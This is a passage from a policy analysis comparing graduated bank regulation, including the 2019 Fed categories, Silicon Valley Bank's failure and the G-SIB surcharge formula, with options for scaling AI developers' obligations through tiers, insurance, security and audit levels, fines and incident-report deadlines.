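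The Fed responded in 2019 with four categories. The table shows the main triggers and how two requirements increased. A stress test estimates a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession. The liquidity rule required a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

| Category | Main trigger | Fed stress test | Liquidity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | G-SIBs | Every year | Full |
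| II | $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | Every year | Full |
| III | $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in certain riskier activities | Every year | Full or reduced, depending on short-term funding |
| IV | $100 billion in assets | Every two years | None, unless the bank had at least $50 billion in short-term wholesale funding |

Category I banks were also subject to the surcharge that rises with their systemic score. The scheme has a few named levels, duties that build on each other, and indicators besides size, which is most of what defenders of tiers ask for.

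Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later. It entered Category IV in 2021. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion from selling some of them. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more when regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

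That April, the Fed published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review partly blames the 2019 categories. It estimates that under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to meet the full liquidity rule and would have been about 9 percent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. The bank would also have faced the Fed's stress test sooner. Under the new rules, its first test was not due until 2024 because of a transition period and a two-year test cycle.

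The review also concluded that the lower standards, the added complexity and a less assertive approach to supervision had together made supervisors slower to act. Barr wrote that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

Others blame the bank's managers and supervisors, and the review contains much evidence for this view. Its first finding is that the board and management failed to manage the bank's risks. Supervisors had 31 open criticisms of the bank when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, and had not made it fix the problems in time. They could have demanded more from the bank whatever its category. Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, objected in a June 2023 speech, *Responsive and Responsible Bank Regulation and Supervision*, that one board member had produced the review and that the others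 had not reviewed it before publication.

The speed of the run also supports the critics. Closing a 17 percent gap in a rule designed for a month of withdrawals would hardly save a bank that is about to lose $140 billion in two days. The liquidity rule might have helped earlier, though, by forcing the bank to hold more cash and fewer long-term bonds, or at least making the problem visible in December. A stress test would have helped only if it had included a sharp rise in interest rates, and the Fed's tests in those years mostly assumed that rates would fall.

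Neither account gives much reason to prefer a single threshold. The old $50 billion threshold would have covered Silicon Valley Bank, but also many banks that Congress thought the rules treated too harshly. A $250 billion threshold would not have covered Silicon Valley Bank. The fault the review identifies is in Category IV's requirements.

The indicators were also poorly suited to this bank's particular risk. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the government insurance limit, and that money was at risk if the bank failed, which gave depositors a strong reason to run. None of the triggers for a higher category counted uninsured deposits, so adding more tiers based on the same triggers would not have moved the bank up.

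Timing may be the weakest point in the case for AI tiers. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size in two years and failed before it had undergone a single Fed stress test under its new category. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical for cybersecurity in about seven months. If a law gave AI developers two or three years to adjust to a higher tier, as bank rules often do, a model could remain under the lower tier's duties until well after its successor had replaced it.

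## The case for obligations that rise continuously with risk

Tiers make the jumps in a rule smaller. Supporters of continuous scaling want no jumps at all, because they see no matching jumps in the danger. A developer at 51 on the invented indicator can probably cause only slightly more harm than one at 49, so it should have to do only slightly more to prevent it. If the law requires forty more days of testing from the developer at 51, the difference comes from where lawmakers drew the line.

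Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that economists define the efficient level of care as the point where a further precaution costs as much as it saves. Suppose every $1 million that a developer spends on safeguards halves the remaining expected harm. If the harm starts at $10 million a year, the first, second and third million prevent $5 million, $2.5 million and $1.25 million of harm. A fourth would prevent only about $0.6 million, so the developer should stop at three. A developer that starts at $20 million should stop at four. If developers can spend in smaller increments, the efficient amount rises smoothly between those two points, but less than proportionally, because doubling the harm justifies spending only $1 million more.

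The fixed cost of supervising each developer can still justify a jump at the entry line, but not a flat requirement above it.

### How the Fed derived its surcharge

Bank regulators have turned this reasoning into a formula. The derivation is in the Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, a 2015 paper that justifies the American surcharges. It starts from a bank's expected impact:

expected impact = probability of failure × harm if the bank fails

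A G-SIB's failure does more harm than another bank's, so if both are equally likely to fail, the G-SIB has the larger expected impact. The surcharge is supposed to make the G-SIB's failure so much less likely that its expected impact falls to that of a reference bank, meaning a large bank that is not a G-SIB.

Suppose the reference bank has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year and its failure would cost the economy $100 billion. Its expected impact is $2 billion a year. Suppose also that each extra percentage point of capital halves the probability of failure.

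| Harm if the bank fails | Probability that gives an expected impact of $2 billion | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 2% | none |
| $200 billion | 1% | 1 point |
| $400 billion | 0.5% | 2 points |
| $800 billion | 0.25% | 3 points |

A bank whose failure would do four times as much harm needs a surcharge two points higher, and one whose failure would do three times as much needs about 1.6 points more. The same calculation works for any amount of harm in between, so the surcharge rises continuously rather than in steps.

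To replace the invented halving with a real relation, the Federal Reserve looked at the profits and losses of the 50 largest American bank holding companies in each quarter from 1987 to 2014. It measured them over four quarters at a time, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The banks lost money slightly more than 5 percent of the time, and most of the losses were below 4 percent of those assets. Fed staff fitted a curve to the worst 5 percent of results and used it to estimate how often a loss would be large enough to use up a given amount of capital. The resulting formula is:

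surcharge = 2.18 × ln(harm from the G-SIB's failure ÷ harm from the reference bank's failure)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula, halving the probability of failure takes about 1.5 points of capital, so a bank that would do four times the harm needs about three extra points, one more than in the illustration. The amount doesn't depend on how much capital banks already hold, because each extra point cuts the probability by about 37 percent.

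The Fed used a bank's systemic score to estimate the harm it would do, and assumed that a bank with twice the score would do twice the harm. It thought the true harm probably rises faster than the score, partly because selling a larger portfolio in a hurry pushes prices down further.

### How wide the results were

The Federal Reserve estimated the 2.18 figure with a 99 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 2.4. It said the real uncertainty is at least that large, since future losses may not resemble past ones. The data leave out some losses that government rescues prevented in 2008, and banks drop out of the data when they fail, but later reforms should make large losses rarer. The Fed could not measure these errors and assumed they roughly cancel out.

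The choice of reference bank mattered more. The Fed considered four, and the table shows the surcharges each would have produced for the highest- and lowest-scoring American G-SIBs under method 1.

| Reference bank | Its score | JPMorgan Chase (score 473) | State Street (score 146) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank with $50 billion in assets | 3 | 9.6–12.4% | 7.4–9.6% |
| A bank with $250 billion in assets | 23 | 5.7–7.4% | 3.5–4.5% |
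| The highest-scoring American bank that was not a G-SIB | 51 | 4.2–5.5% | 2.0–2.6% |
| An imaginary bank exactly at the entry line | 130 | 2.5–3.2% | 0.2–0.3% |

The range within each row is the statistical uncertainty. The rows differ because of a decision about how much expected harm to tolerate, which no amount of loss data can determine. The Fed chose the last row for method 1, mainly because it matched the international standard.

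That row gives State Street a surcharge of at most 0.3 percent, but the rule gave every G-SIB at least 1 percent. The Fed defended the minimum by citing the fixed cost of running a surcharge for each bank and the difficulty of knowing exactly where systemic importance begins. These may be good reasons, but they are separate from the expected-impact calculation, in which the surcharge starts at zero at the G-SIB threshold and rises gradually. The Fed also replaced the curve with bands to keep requirements stable. Its 2026 proposal would narrow the bands but keep the minimum.

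### A surcharge with no bands

*An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge* (Jiron, Passmore and Werman, 2021), written by three members of the Fed's staff, works out what a continuous surcharge would look like. It uses the results of 351 large banks around the world and a statistical method designed for rare, extreme events. It estimates that a bank with no surcharge has a 2.15 percent chance of failing in a year, and a bank with a 1 percent surcharge a 1.45 percent chance. The lower the probability already is, the more capital it takes to reduce it further. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1 percent takes 1.1 percentage points of capital, while lowering it from 1 to 0.5 percent takes 2.3.

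Jiron and colleagues produced two versions of the surcharge, which differ in how they measure the harm a bank's failure would do. The first sets the harm curve so that surcharges stay close to their existing levels. The second uses share prices to estimate how much the world stock market falls when a particular bank does very badly. On data for the end of 2018, JPMorgan's surcharge would be 2.58 percent in the first version and 5.81 percent in the second. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the difference is about $32 billion in required capital. They say that nobody knows the true relation between a bank's score and the harm its failure would do, so neither version is necessarily right.

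The stock-market version supports the principle behind continuous scaling. Jiron and colleagues allowed for a sudden increase in harm at the line between G-SIBs and other banks but found no clear sign of one, and harm rose with the score on both sides of the line. Their other version has a jump of about 0.9 points at the line, but only because they fitted it to the existing rule, which has a jump there. The stock-market evidence is only suggestive because stock-market losses are just part of the damage a banking crisis does.

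### What the same derivation would need for AI

For an AI developer, the equivalent rule is that the probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by the harm it would do, should be no higher than for a reference developer on which lawmakers are content to impose no extra duties. Lawmakers could also set the acceptable risk directly. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). To turn either rule into a requirement, a regulator would need to measure both harm and safeguards, and to know how the amount of safeguard affects the probability of harm.

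The usual AI indicators don't measure harm in this sense. The Fed could at least argue that twice the systemic score means about twice the damage, but there is no similar reason to think that a model trained with ten times the compute would do ten times the damage. Developers' own capability levels relate more directly to the danger, but they don't quantify the harm either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI's framework for defining its High and Critical levels without explicitly estimating the likelihood or size of the harm.

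Murray and colleagues at SaferAI are trying to fill this gap. They estimate the expected yearly damage from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If an AI model lets each group make six attempts and raises the success rate to 10 percent, the expected damage rises to $60 million a year, of which $40 million is due to the model.

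In the real method, experts estimate how each of these numbers would change with a model's scores on standard tests. They give ranges, which a computer combines through repeated random draws to estimate, for example, the probability that yearly damage will exceed a certain sum. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method with both human experts and language models simulating experts. The paper suggests that regulators could begin to define thresholds by expected harm.

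An early measure of harm exists, at least for cyberattacks. Its main weakness is that there are few records of damage traceable to AI, which makes the estimates hard to check. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for frontier AI "nascent" and adds that researchers have not properly explored the limits of relying on expert opinion.

A regulator can measure individual safeguards, such as days of testing, the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks, or the number of employees who can copy a model. But unlike capital, these safeguards have no common unit that would let the regulator add them up.

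The relation between safeguards and the probability of harm is the hardest to estimate. The Fed had 27 years of results from dozens of banks, but an AI regulator would have to know how much ten more days of testing would lower the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Laboratory tests can measure how often a single filter fails, but estimating how often several safeguards fail together requires an assumption about whether their failures are independent. If two filters each stop 90 percent of attacks and fail independently, 1 percent of attacks get past both. If the same trick defeats both filters, up to 10 percent get through. Murray and colleagues note that simple ways of combining such evidence often assume independence without good reason.

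### Letting insurers set the price

A government could require developers to buy liability insurance instead of devising its own formula for how obligations rise with risk. Insurers would then have to estimate the expected losses, and they would have a reason to be accurate because they pay the claims. A developer's premium should rise or fall as its risk does. Lawmakers would still need a threshold to decide who must insure, but premiums could vary continuously above it.

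A continuous obligation rewards a company's care only if the measure it is based on changes with that care. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium according to a rating from the inspection. By contrast, the American fund that pays for oil spills is financed mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a company's contribution rises smoothly with the amount of oil but stays the same however carefully the company handles it. Trout expects such a fund to do nothing for safety.

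*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers have mostly not priced the risks of advanced AI, and that much of the exposure is hidden in ordinary policies that never mention AI. The paper recommends that insurers use a system's test results and safeguards to set premiums, because past claims go out of date too quickly. Insurers would repeat the tests often, for example every quarter, and could raise the premium or withdraw cover if a customer failed to fix a problem. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would gain from a larger market, and several co-authors work for other insurers.

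Some evidence from cyber insurance suggests that this sort of supervision helps. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which the cyber losses of insured businesses rose by about 70 percent over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250 percent. However, businesses that buy insurance may have been more careful from the start, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers improve security.

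Insurance against catastrophes is hard to find. Trout thinks insurers would probably not offer cover much above $500 million by default. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects cover of up to a few hundred million dollars to cost about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit (the most the insurer will pay), or $12 million to $20 million for a $200 million policy. Ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent. At 6 to 10 percent, a developer is probably paying mostly for the insurer's uncertainty, so halving the developer's real risk might lower the premium very little.

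Trout would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against catastrophes, and would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so each has a reason to watch the others. The law would forbid a developer to meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, since that would leave the risk inside the company.

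Even this premium stops rising at some point, because an insurer does not cover losses above the policy limit. Suppose two developers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year, but one disaster would do $2 billion of harm and the other $200 billion. With a $2 billion limit, the insurer expects to pay $2 million a year for either developer, although the expected annual harm is $2 million for one and $200 million for the other. Like obligations under a single threshold, premiums would stop rising, though at a higher level of risk. Trout and colleagues accept that the largest risks also need other arrangements, such as government backstops.

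### Capital covers any loss, but safeguards don't

A bank's capital absorbs losses whether they come from bad mortgages, fraud or a collapse in share prices, so the Fed could ask how much capital a bank needs without predicting what will go wrong. But AI safeguards work against particular hazards, and a developer can't make up for weak safeguards against one hazard by spending more on another. A filter that blocks questions about viruses, for example, does nothing to stop a model from attacking a computer network.

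Supporters of continuous scaling can reply that capital protects a bank against fewer kinds of risk than it seems to. It gives only limited help against a run on deposits, which is why regulators also have liquidity rules. Some AI precautions, such as protecting a model from theft or being able to shut it down quickly, also cover many hazards.

Supporters of continuous obligations can also propose a separate scale for each hazard. The EU's Code of Practice names four main systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer whose model is good at hacking but weak at biology would then have heavier obligations for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. This answers the objection in principle but makes the problem of evidence worse. With four hazards and five kinds of safeguard, a regulator might have to estimate twenty relations,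 while the Fed had to estimate only one and had decades of data.

Insurance is the obligation most like capital, because money can compensate victims whatever caused the harm. But insurance pays only after the harm has happened. It makes harm less likely only if the premium leads the developer to adopt the right safeguards, so the insurer still has to understand each hazard.

AI safeguards also face people who want to misuse a model and keep looking for ways past its filters, so a relation between safeguards and risk that a regulator measures one year may no longer hold the next. Mortgage losses don't adapt in this way to get around a bank's capital.

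### Whether a fine scale misleads

Critics can accept the principle and still object that a requirement such as 37.2 days of testing implies knowledge that nobody has. Even with far better data, the Federal Reserve ran into this problem when it considered setting each bank's surcharge by weighing all the surcharge's costs and benefits to society. It rejected the idea partly because it could not estimate them precisely enough for individual banks.

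Under the Fed's formula, a regulator who overestimates the harm tenfold would set the surcharge about 5 percentage points too high, twice the 2.5 percent that the FSB lists for JPMorgan. Estimates of the harm from AI catastrophes could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If they were, a scale that distinguished developers whose estimated harm differed by 5 percent would rank them mostly by chance, even without any noise in the indicators.

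Supporters reply that coarse rules depend on the same estimates but leave them unstated. Lawmakers who require the same testing from everyone above 10^26 FLOP have in effect decided that the danger is about equal above the line and small below it. Jiron and colleagues similarly argue that the Basel buckets imply a relation between capital and failure that the Basel Committee never states. When regulators write the relation down, other people can find mistakes in it. Murray and colleagues argue that if a risk model predicts AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and the recorded damage barely changes, its makers know they have to revise it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

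This is a good argument for making and publishing numerical estimates, but a weaker one for attaching a legal duty to every small difference between them. Murray and colleagues describe an intermediate method, developed by other researchers, that sorts AI risks into ten levels using bands of likelihood and harm that span orders of magnitude. A regulator could start with bands that wide, compare its predictions with recorded losses every year, and narrow the bands for hazards where the predictions prove accurate. Cyberattacks would be the natural place to begin, because they are frequent and much of the damage is financial. There may never be enough cases of engineered pandemics to justify narrower bands for them.

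## Which AI obligations can be increased by degrees

Many AI duties can't be set by amount, so even a regulator who knew exactly how dangerous each developer was couldn't adjust all of them to match. The Federal Reserve can raise a bank's surcharge by a tenth of a percentage point, but a developer's duty to protect whistleblowers can't be raised in such increments.

One way to sort duties is to ask whether a regulator could require 10 percent more of each. On-or-off duties can't be increased this way, because a developer has either done them or it hasn't. Other duties form a ladder, so a regulator can demand more only by moving the developer to a new level with different requirements. The rest are quantities, which a regulator can raise by any amount.

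| Kind of duty | Examples | What lawmakers can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| On or off | Publishing a safety framework, protecting whistleblowers, making no false statements | Who has the duty |
| Ladder | Protecting a model against theft, hiring an outside auditor | Who has the duty, and at what level |
| Quantity | Frequency of audits, amount of testing, supervisory fees, insurance cover, fines | Who has the duty, and how much of it |

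A duty that either applies in full or not at all always has a single threshold, though lawmakers can set different thresholds for different duties. Duties that can be made stricter in steps suit graduated tiers. Only duties set as quantities can scale continuously.

### On-or-off duties

SB 53 bans all frontier developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, but requires only large ones to have a safety framework. The ban places almost no burden on an honest developer, so there is little reason to exempt any frontier developer from it. Writing and following a framework takes skilled staff, so there is a stronger reason to set a higher threshold for that requirement.

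Many on-or-off duties include quantities, such as deadlines. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a large frontier developer must give an anonymous whistleblower monthly updates on its investigation, and must publish any material change to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months. Lawmakers could shorten these periods for developers with more dangerous models, but the benefit would be modest because reviewing a weak framework twice as often doesn't make it much stronger.

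### Five levels of security

A thief who copies a model's weights (its parameters) can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't get the copy back. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. The report defines five security levels according to which attackers each should stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

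| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, security staff always available |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
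| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND acknowledges that its security levels divide a continuum of attackers' abilities, but protection increases less smoothly. A developer that doubles its budget for software security but leaves its data centre unguarded is still easy to steal from. SL2 leaves a similar gap because it isn't designed to stop thefts by employees, which RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer has to adopt most of the SL3 package before it has much protection against its own staff.

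RAND gives no prices for the levels, but says that cost and effort rise significantly from one to the next. At SL4, a developer has to accept slower and less convenient work, and at SL5 it must put security well ahead of keeping its service running. Some of RAND's experts thought the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

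The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. A legislator can therefore write the lower levels into law with some confidence, but the most dangerous models need the higher ones. RAND says its lists are a guide for security teams and not a compliance regime.

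In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of the requirements. Lawmakers can now refer to that standard, but its existence doesn't prove that any developer can meet it.

The EU already has a loose version of this ladder, in which each developer chooses its own level. Under the Code, each signatory names the attackers it intends to stop, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. It may add protections in stages as those capabilities increase. It must also tell the AI Office how far its protections match outside guidance, such as the RAND report that the Code gives as an example.

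A law that assigned levels would have to allow for construction time. If a developer starts work on SL4 only after a test shows that its new model needs it, the model may spend months or years with too little protection. RAND normally recommends finishing one level before investing in the next, but it advises starting the slowest measures early if an organisation must climb several levels within a few years. Lawmakers could tie the duty to forecasts instead of test results. Signatories to the Code must already estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their models has reached, so a regulator could require a developer to start building a year before that date. But a developer would then save money by forecasting slow progress.

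Developers also have to guard the techniques that make AI systems better, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes another five levels for protecting them. An employee can give away a technique in a short conversation, so hardware limits on outgoing data are much less useful here than they are for weights. A developer could reasonably be at a high level for its weights and a lower one for its techniques, and a law with a single security tier would not distinguish between the two.

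### Four levels of audit

A higher security level makes a model harder to steal, whereas a higher audit level lets outsiders judge more confidently whether the developer's safety claims are true. An audit makes the model safer only if somebody acts on the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
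|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; they can query several versions of a model | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; failures of basic safeguards | Anything the company conceals; gaps between its documents and its practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more; internal documents, computing records, staff interviews, partial access to the model's inner workings | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
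| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

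Brundage and colleagues call the audit cost figures loose and very uncertain. If the figures are roughly right, cost is a poor reason to exempt the biggest developers from the higher audit levels. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue would spend less than 0.02 percent of it on an audit costing $5 million a year. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend at least 5 percent of it on an AAL-2 audit.

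A better reason for restraint is that nobody can yet carry out the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, so lawmakers who want graduated audits have only two levels to work with for now. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if substantial investment began soon.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general, defined as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. As a near-term goal, they recommend AAL-2 for the companies closest to the lead, such as those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. The indicator is a time lag, so it depends on the rest of the field, much as a bank's score under the Basel method depends on other banks. A developer that stood still would drop out of the upper group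 without any change in the law. That makes sense if danger depends on being ahead of everyone else's defences, but less sense if an older model can still help somebody make a biological weapon.

State laws have treated outside evaluation as a yes-or-no requirement. CSIS reports that an early version of New York's RAISE Act included the requirement and that the signed law dropped it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Illinois has since adopted the same yearly audit for every large frontier developer. A cheap AAL-1 audit for most developers and a deeper one for a few might have been an easier compromise in New York and California, though opponents of any outside access would have resisted that too.

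Even an audit at the highest level gives false assurance if the auditor checks only whether a developer follows its own weak framework. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also compare each company's practices with regulations and the best practice in the industry. The four audit levels cover only how thorough an audit is, so lawmakers who require audits also have to decide what standard the auditor should apply.

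### Amounts of testing and frequency of audits

Testing obligations most resemble the days of outside testing in the invented example, since a regulator can require more days, testers or computing time in any amount. The Code of Practice instead requires managers to give their risk staff enough people, money and computing power for the risks involved, without specifying amounts.

Another of the Code's duties could scale more exactly with training compute, without lawmakers having to define any tiers. During a model's development, signatories must run light tests at "trigger points" that they choose, for example when training has used a certain amount of compute. Suppose a developer sets the first trigger at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and another at each doubling after that. A model that stops at 3 × 10^25 would have one round of tests, one that reaches 10^26 would have three, and one that reaches 10^27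 would have six.

Counting tests is much easier than judging their quality. A developer could spend 40 days of testing on questions it already knows its model will refuse to answer. Some dangerous capabilities appear only when skilled testers work hard to bring them out, and Brundage and colleagues list these among the things an AAL-1 audit misses. Requiring 60 days of testing instead of 40 may improve safety less than requiring better testers.

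The frequency of audits can also be increased by degrees, but danger is only one reason to increase it. Brundage and colleagues would set the frequency mainly by how fast the thing being audited changes. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident when it happens, and use software to monitor the public service continuously. A yearly audit leaves outsiders with findings that are six months old on average. A quarterly audit cuts that to six weeks, which is still too long if a company changes its filters every week.

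Fees, fines and insurance cover are the easiest obligations to scale because they are sums of money, but they don't act directly on the model. A larger fee doesn't make a model refuse dangerous requests, and a fine does so only if it changes how the developer behaves. Most precautions that act directly on the model or the people around it can be increased only in steps, or depend on quality that is hard to express as a number. This limits how far AI law can copy the bank surcharge, which is both a sum of money and the safeguard itself.

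### Fines with and without a scale

The EU scales its largest fines with revenue. Under the current text of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation for every large frontier developer. The table assumes an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

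| Annual revenue | Largest EU fine | As a share of revenue | Largest SB 53 penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | About $17 million | 17% | None, because only large developers face penalties |
| $600 million | $18 million | 3% | $1 million |
| $30 billion | $900 million | 3% | $1 million |

California would have to prove 18 violations by a company with $600 million in revenue, or 900 by one with $30 billion, to match the EU's maximum penalty. The EU maximum is a fixed amount for companies with up to €500 million in revenue and rises in proportion to revenue above that. The fixed amount takes a larger share of revenue from smaller companies, so the rule is harshest, at least on paper, for the developers that many AI laws try to spare.

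These are maximum fines. Under both laws, the actual amount depends on how serious the violation was. The Commission must also consider how long the violation lasted, whether the fine would be proportionate, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

Suppose either company could save $5 million by leaving out a required safeguard, with a one in four chance of being caught. Under SB 53's maximum, the expected penalty would be $250,000, which would deter neither company. Under the EU's maximum, the expected fine would be $4.5 million for the smaller company, slightly less than it would save, and $225 million for the larger one. Bad publicity, lawsuits and lost customers would add to these figures. Even so, a fixed maximum has a much weaker effect on companies that make expensive decisions.

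A maximum fine can be based on a model's cost instead of the developer's revenue. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the maximum would be $20 million and then $60 million. An earlier version of SB 53 already had a fixed maximum of $10 million, which legislators later reduced, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

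### Deadlines that depend on the incident

Developers usually have less time to report more serious accidents. Signatories to the EU's Code have between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. The law firm BCLP lists the deadline as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

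SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. CSIS notes that New York allows 72 hours.

These deadlines depend on the event, not the developer. If a model shuts down a power grid, a small signatory has the same two days to report it as the largest. This is right because a hospital without electricity needs help equally soon whoever built the model. Lawmakers can therefore vary this obligation by degrees without ranking developers, measuring compute or predicting which model will be dangerous.

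Developers have to judge how severe an incident is before they have finished investigating it. SB 53 eases this difficulty by letting them amend an incomplete report when they learn more. Deadlines that varied continuously with severity, such as 3.7 days for one breach and 4.1 for another, would only make the judgement harder.

### A mixed scheme

A law can give each duty the design that suits it. Suppose one covers every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and has these parts:

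- A fixed core: every covered developer publishes a framework, protects whistleblowers, makes no false statements about risk, and reports incidents by deadlines that depend on severity.
- Two audit levels: every covered developer has an AAL-1 audit each year, and those within three months of the state of the art have an AAL-2 audit instead.
- A proportional fee: every covered developer pays the regulator 0.1 percent of its yearly spending on AI research and development.

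Birch and Cedar, two of the invented companies, both trained models with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose Birch spends $400 million a year on AI research and its model is eight months behind the leaders, while Cedar spends $15 billion and is among the leaders. The middle column shows what happens if Birch catches up without spending more. The audit costs follow Brundage and colleagues' estimates.

| | Birch, eight months behind | Birch, after catching up | Cedar |
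|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly audit | AAL-1, about $0.5 million | AAL-2, at least $1 million | AAL-2, at least $1 million |
| Fee | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $15 million |
| Audit and fee together | About $0.9 million | At least $1.4 million | At least $16 million |

Birch's audit gets deeper when its model becomes more advanced, although the company is no richer. Cedar pays almost forty times Birch's fee because it spends almost forty times as much on research. The fee pays for the officials who supervise Cedar and isn't meant to make the company safer. A regulator's workload probably grows with the amount of research a company does, though less than proportionally.

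The fee is one of the easier parts to verify because accountants already check what companies spend. But the law would have to define AI research, and a company could label some of its research spending as ordinary software development. Revenue would be easier to check, but it is less closely related to the regulator's work.

Within the fixed core, anyone can see whether a developer has published a framework. A regulator can compare the date of an incident report with the developer's internal records, but may never learn of an unreported incident. SB 53 helps a little by letting the public report incidents too. Retaliation against a whistleblower usually comes to light only if the whistleblower complains.

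A regulator can confirm that an audit took place, how long it lasted and what the auditors had access to, which is enough to tell AAL-1 from AAL-2. Whether the auditors did good work is harder to know. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate body that could inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

The trigger for the deeper audit is the weakest part. Officials can test the models that a company sells, but Birch might have a much better one that it uses only internally. An AAL-1 audit wouldn't reveal a concealed model, so Birch could stay at the lower level when it belongs in the higher one. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-2 auditors can't reliably find secret training runs either. Until AAL-3 is feasible, the regulator would depend on an employee to report the hidden model, which is another reason to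 protect whistleblowers at every covered developer from the start.

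## What happens close to a threshold: measurement error and avoidance

Officials could put Birch at the wrong audit level because they misjudge how far its model is behind the leaders, or because Birch makes the model look weaker than it is. Any rule based on an indicator is open to both error and avoidance. Single thresholds, tiers and slopes differ in which firms these problems affect and how much each mistake matters.

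### A model just under the line

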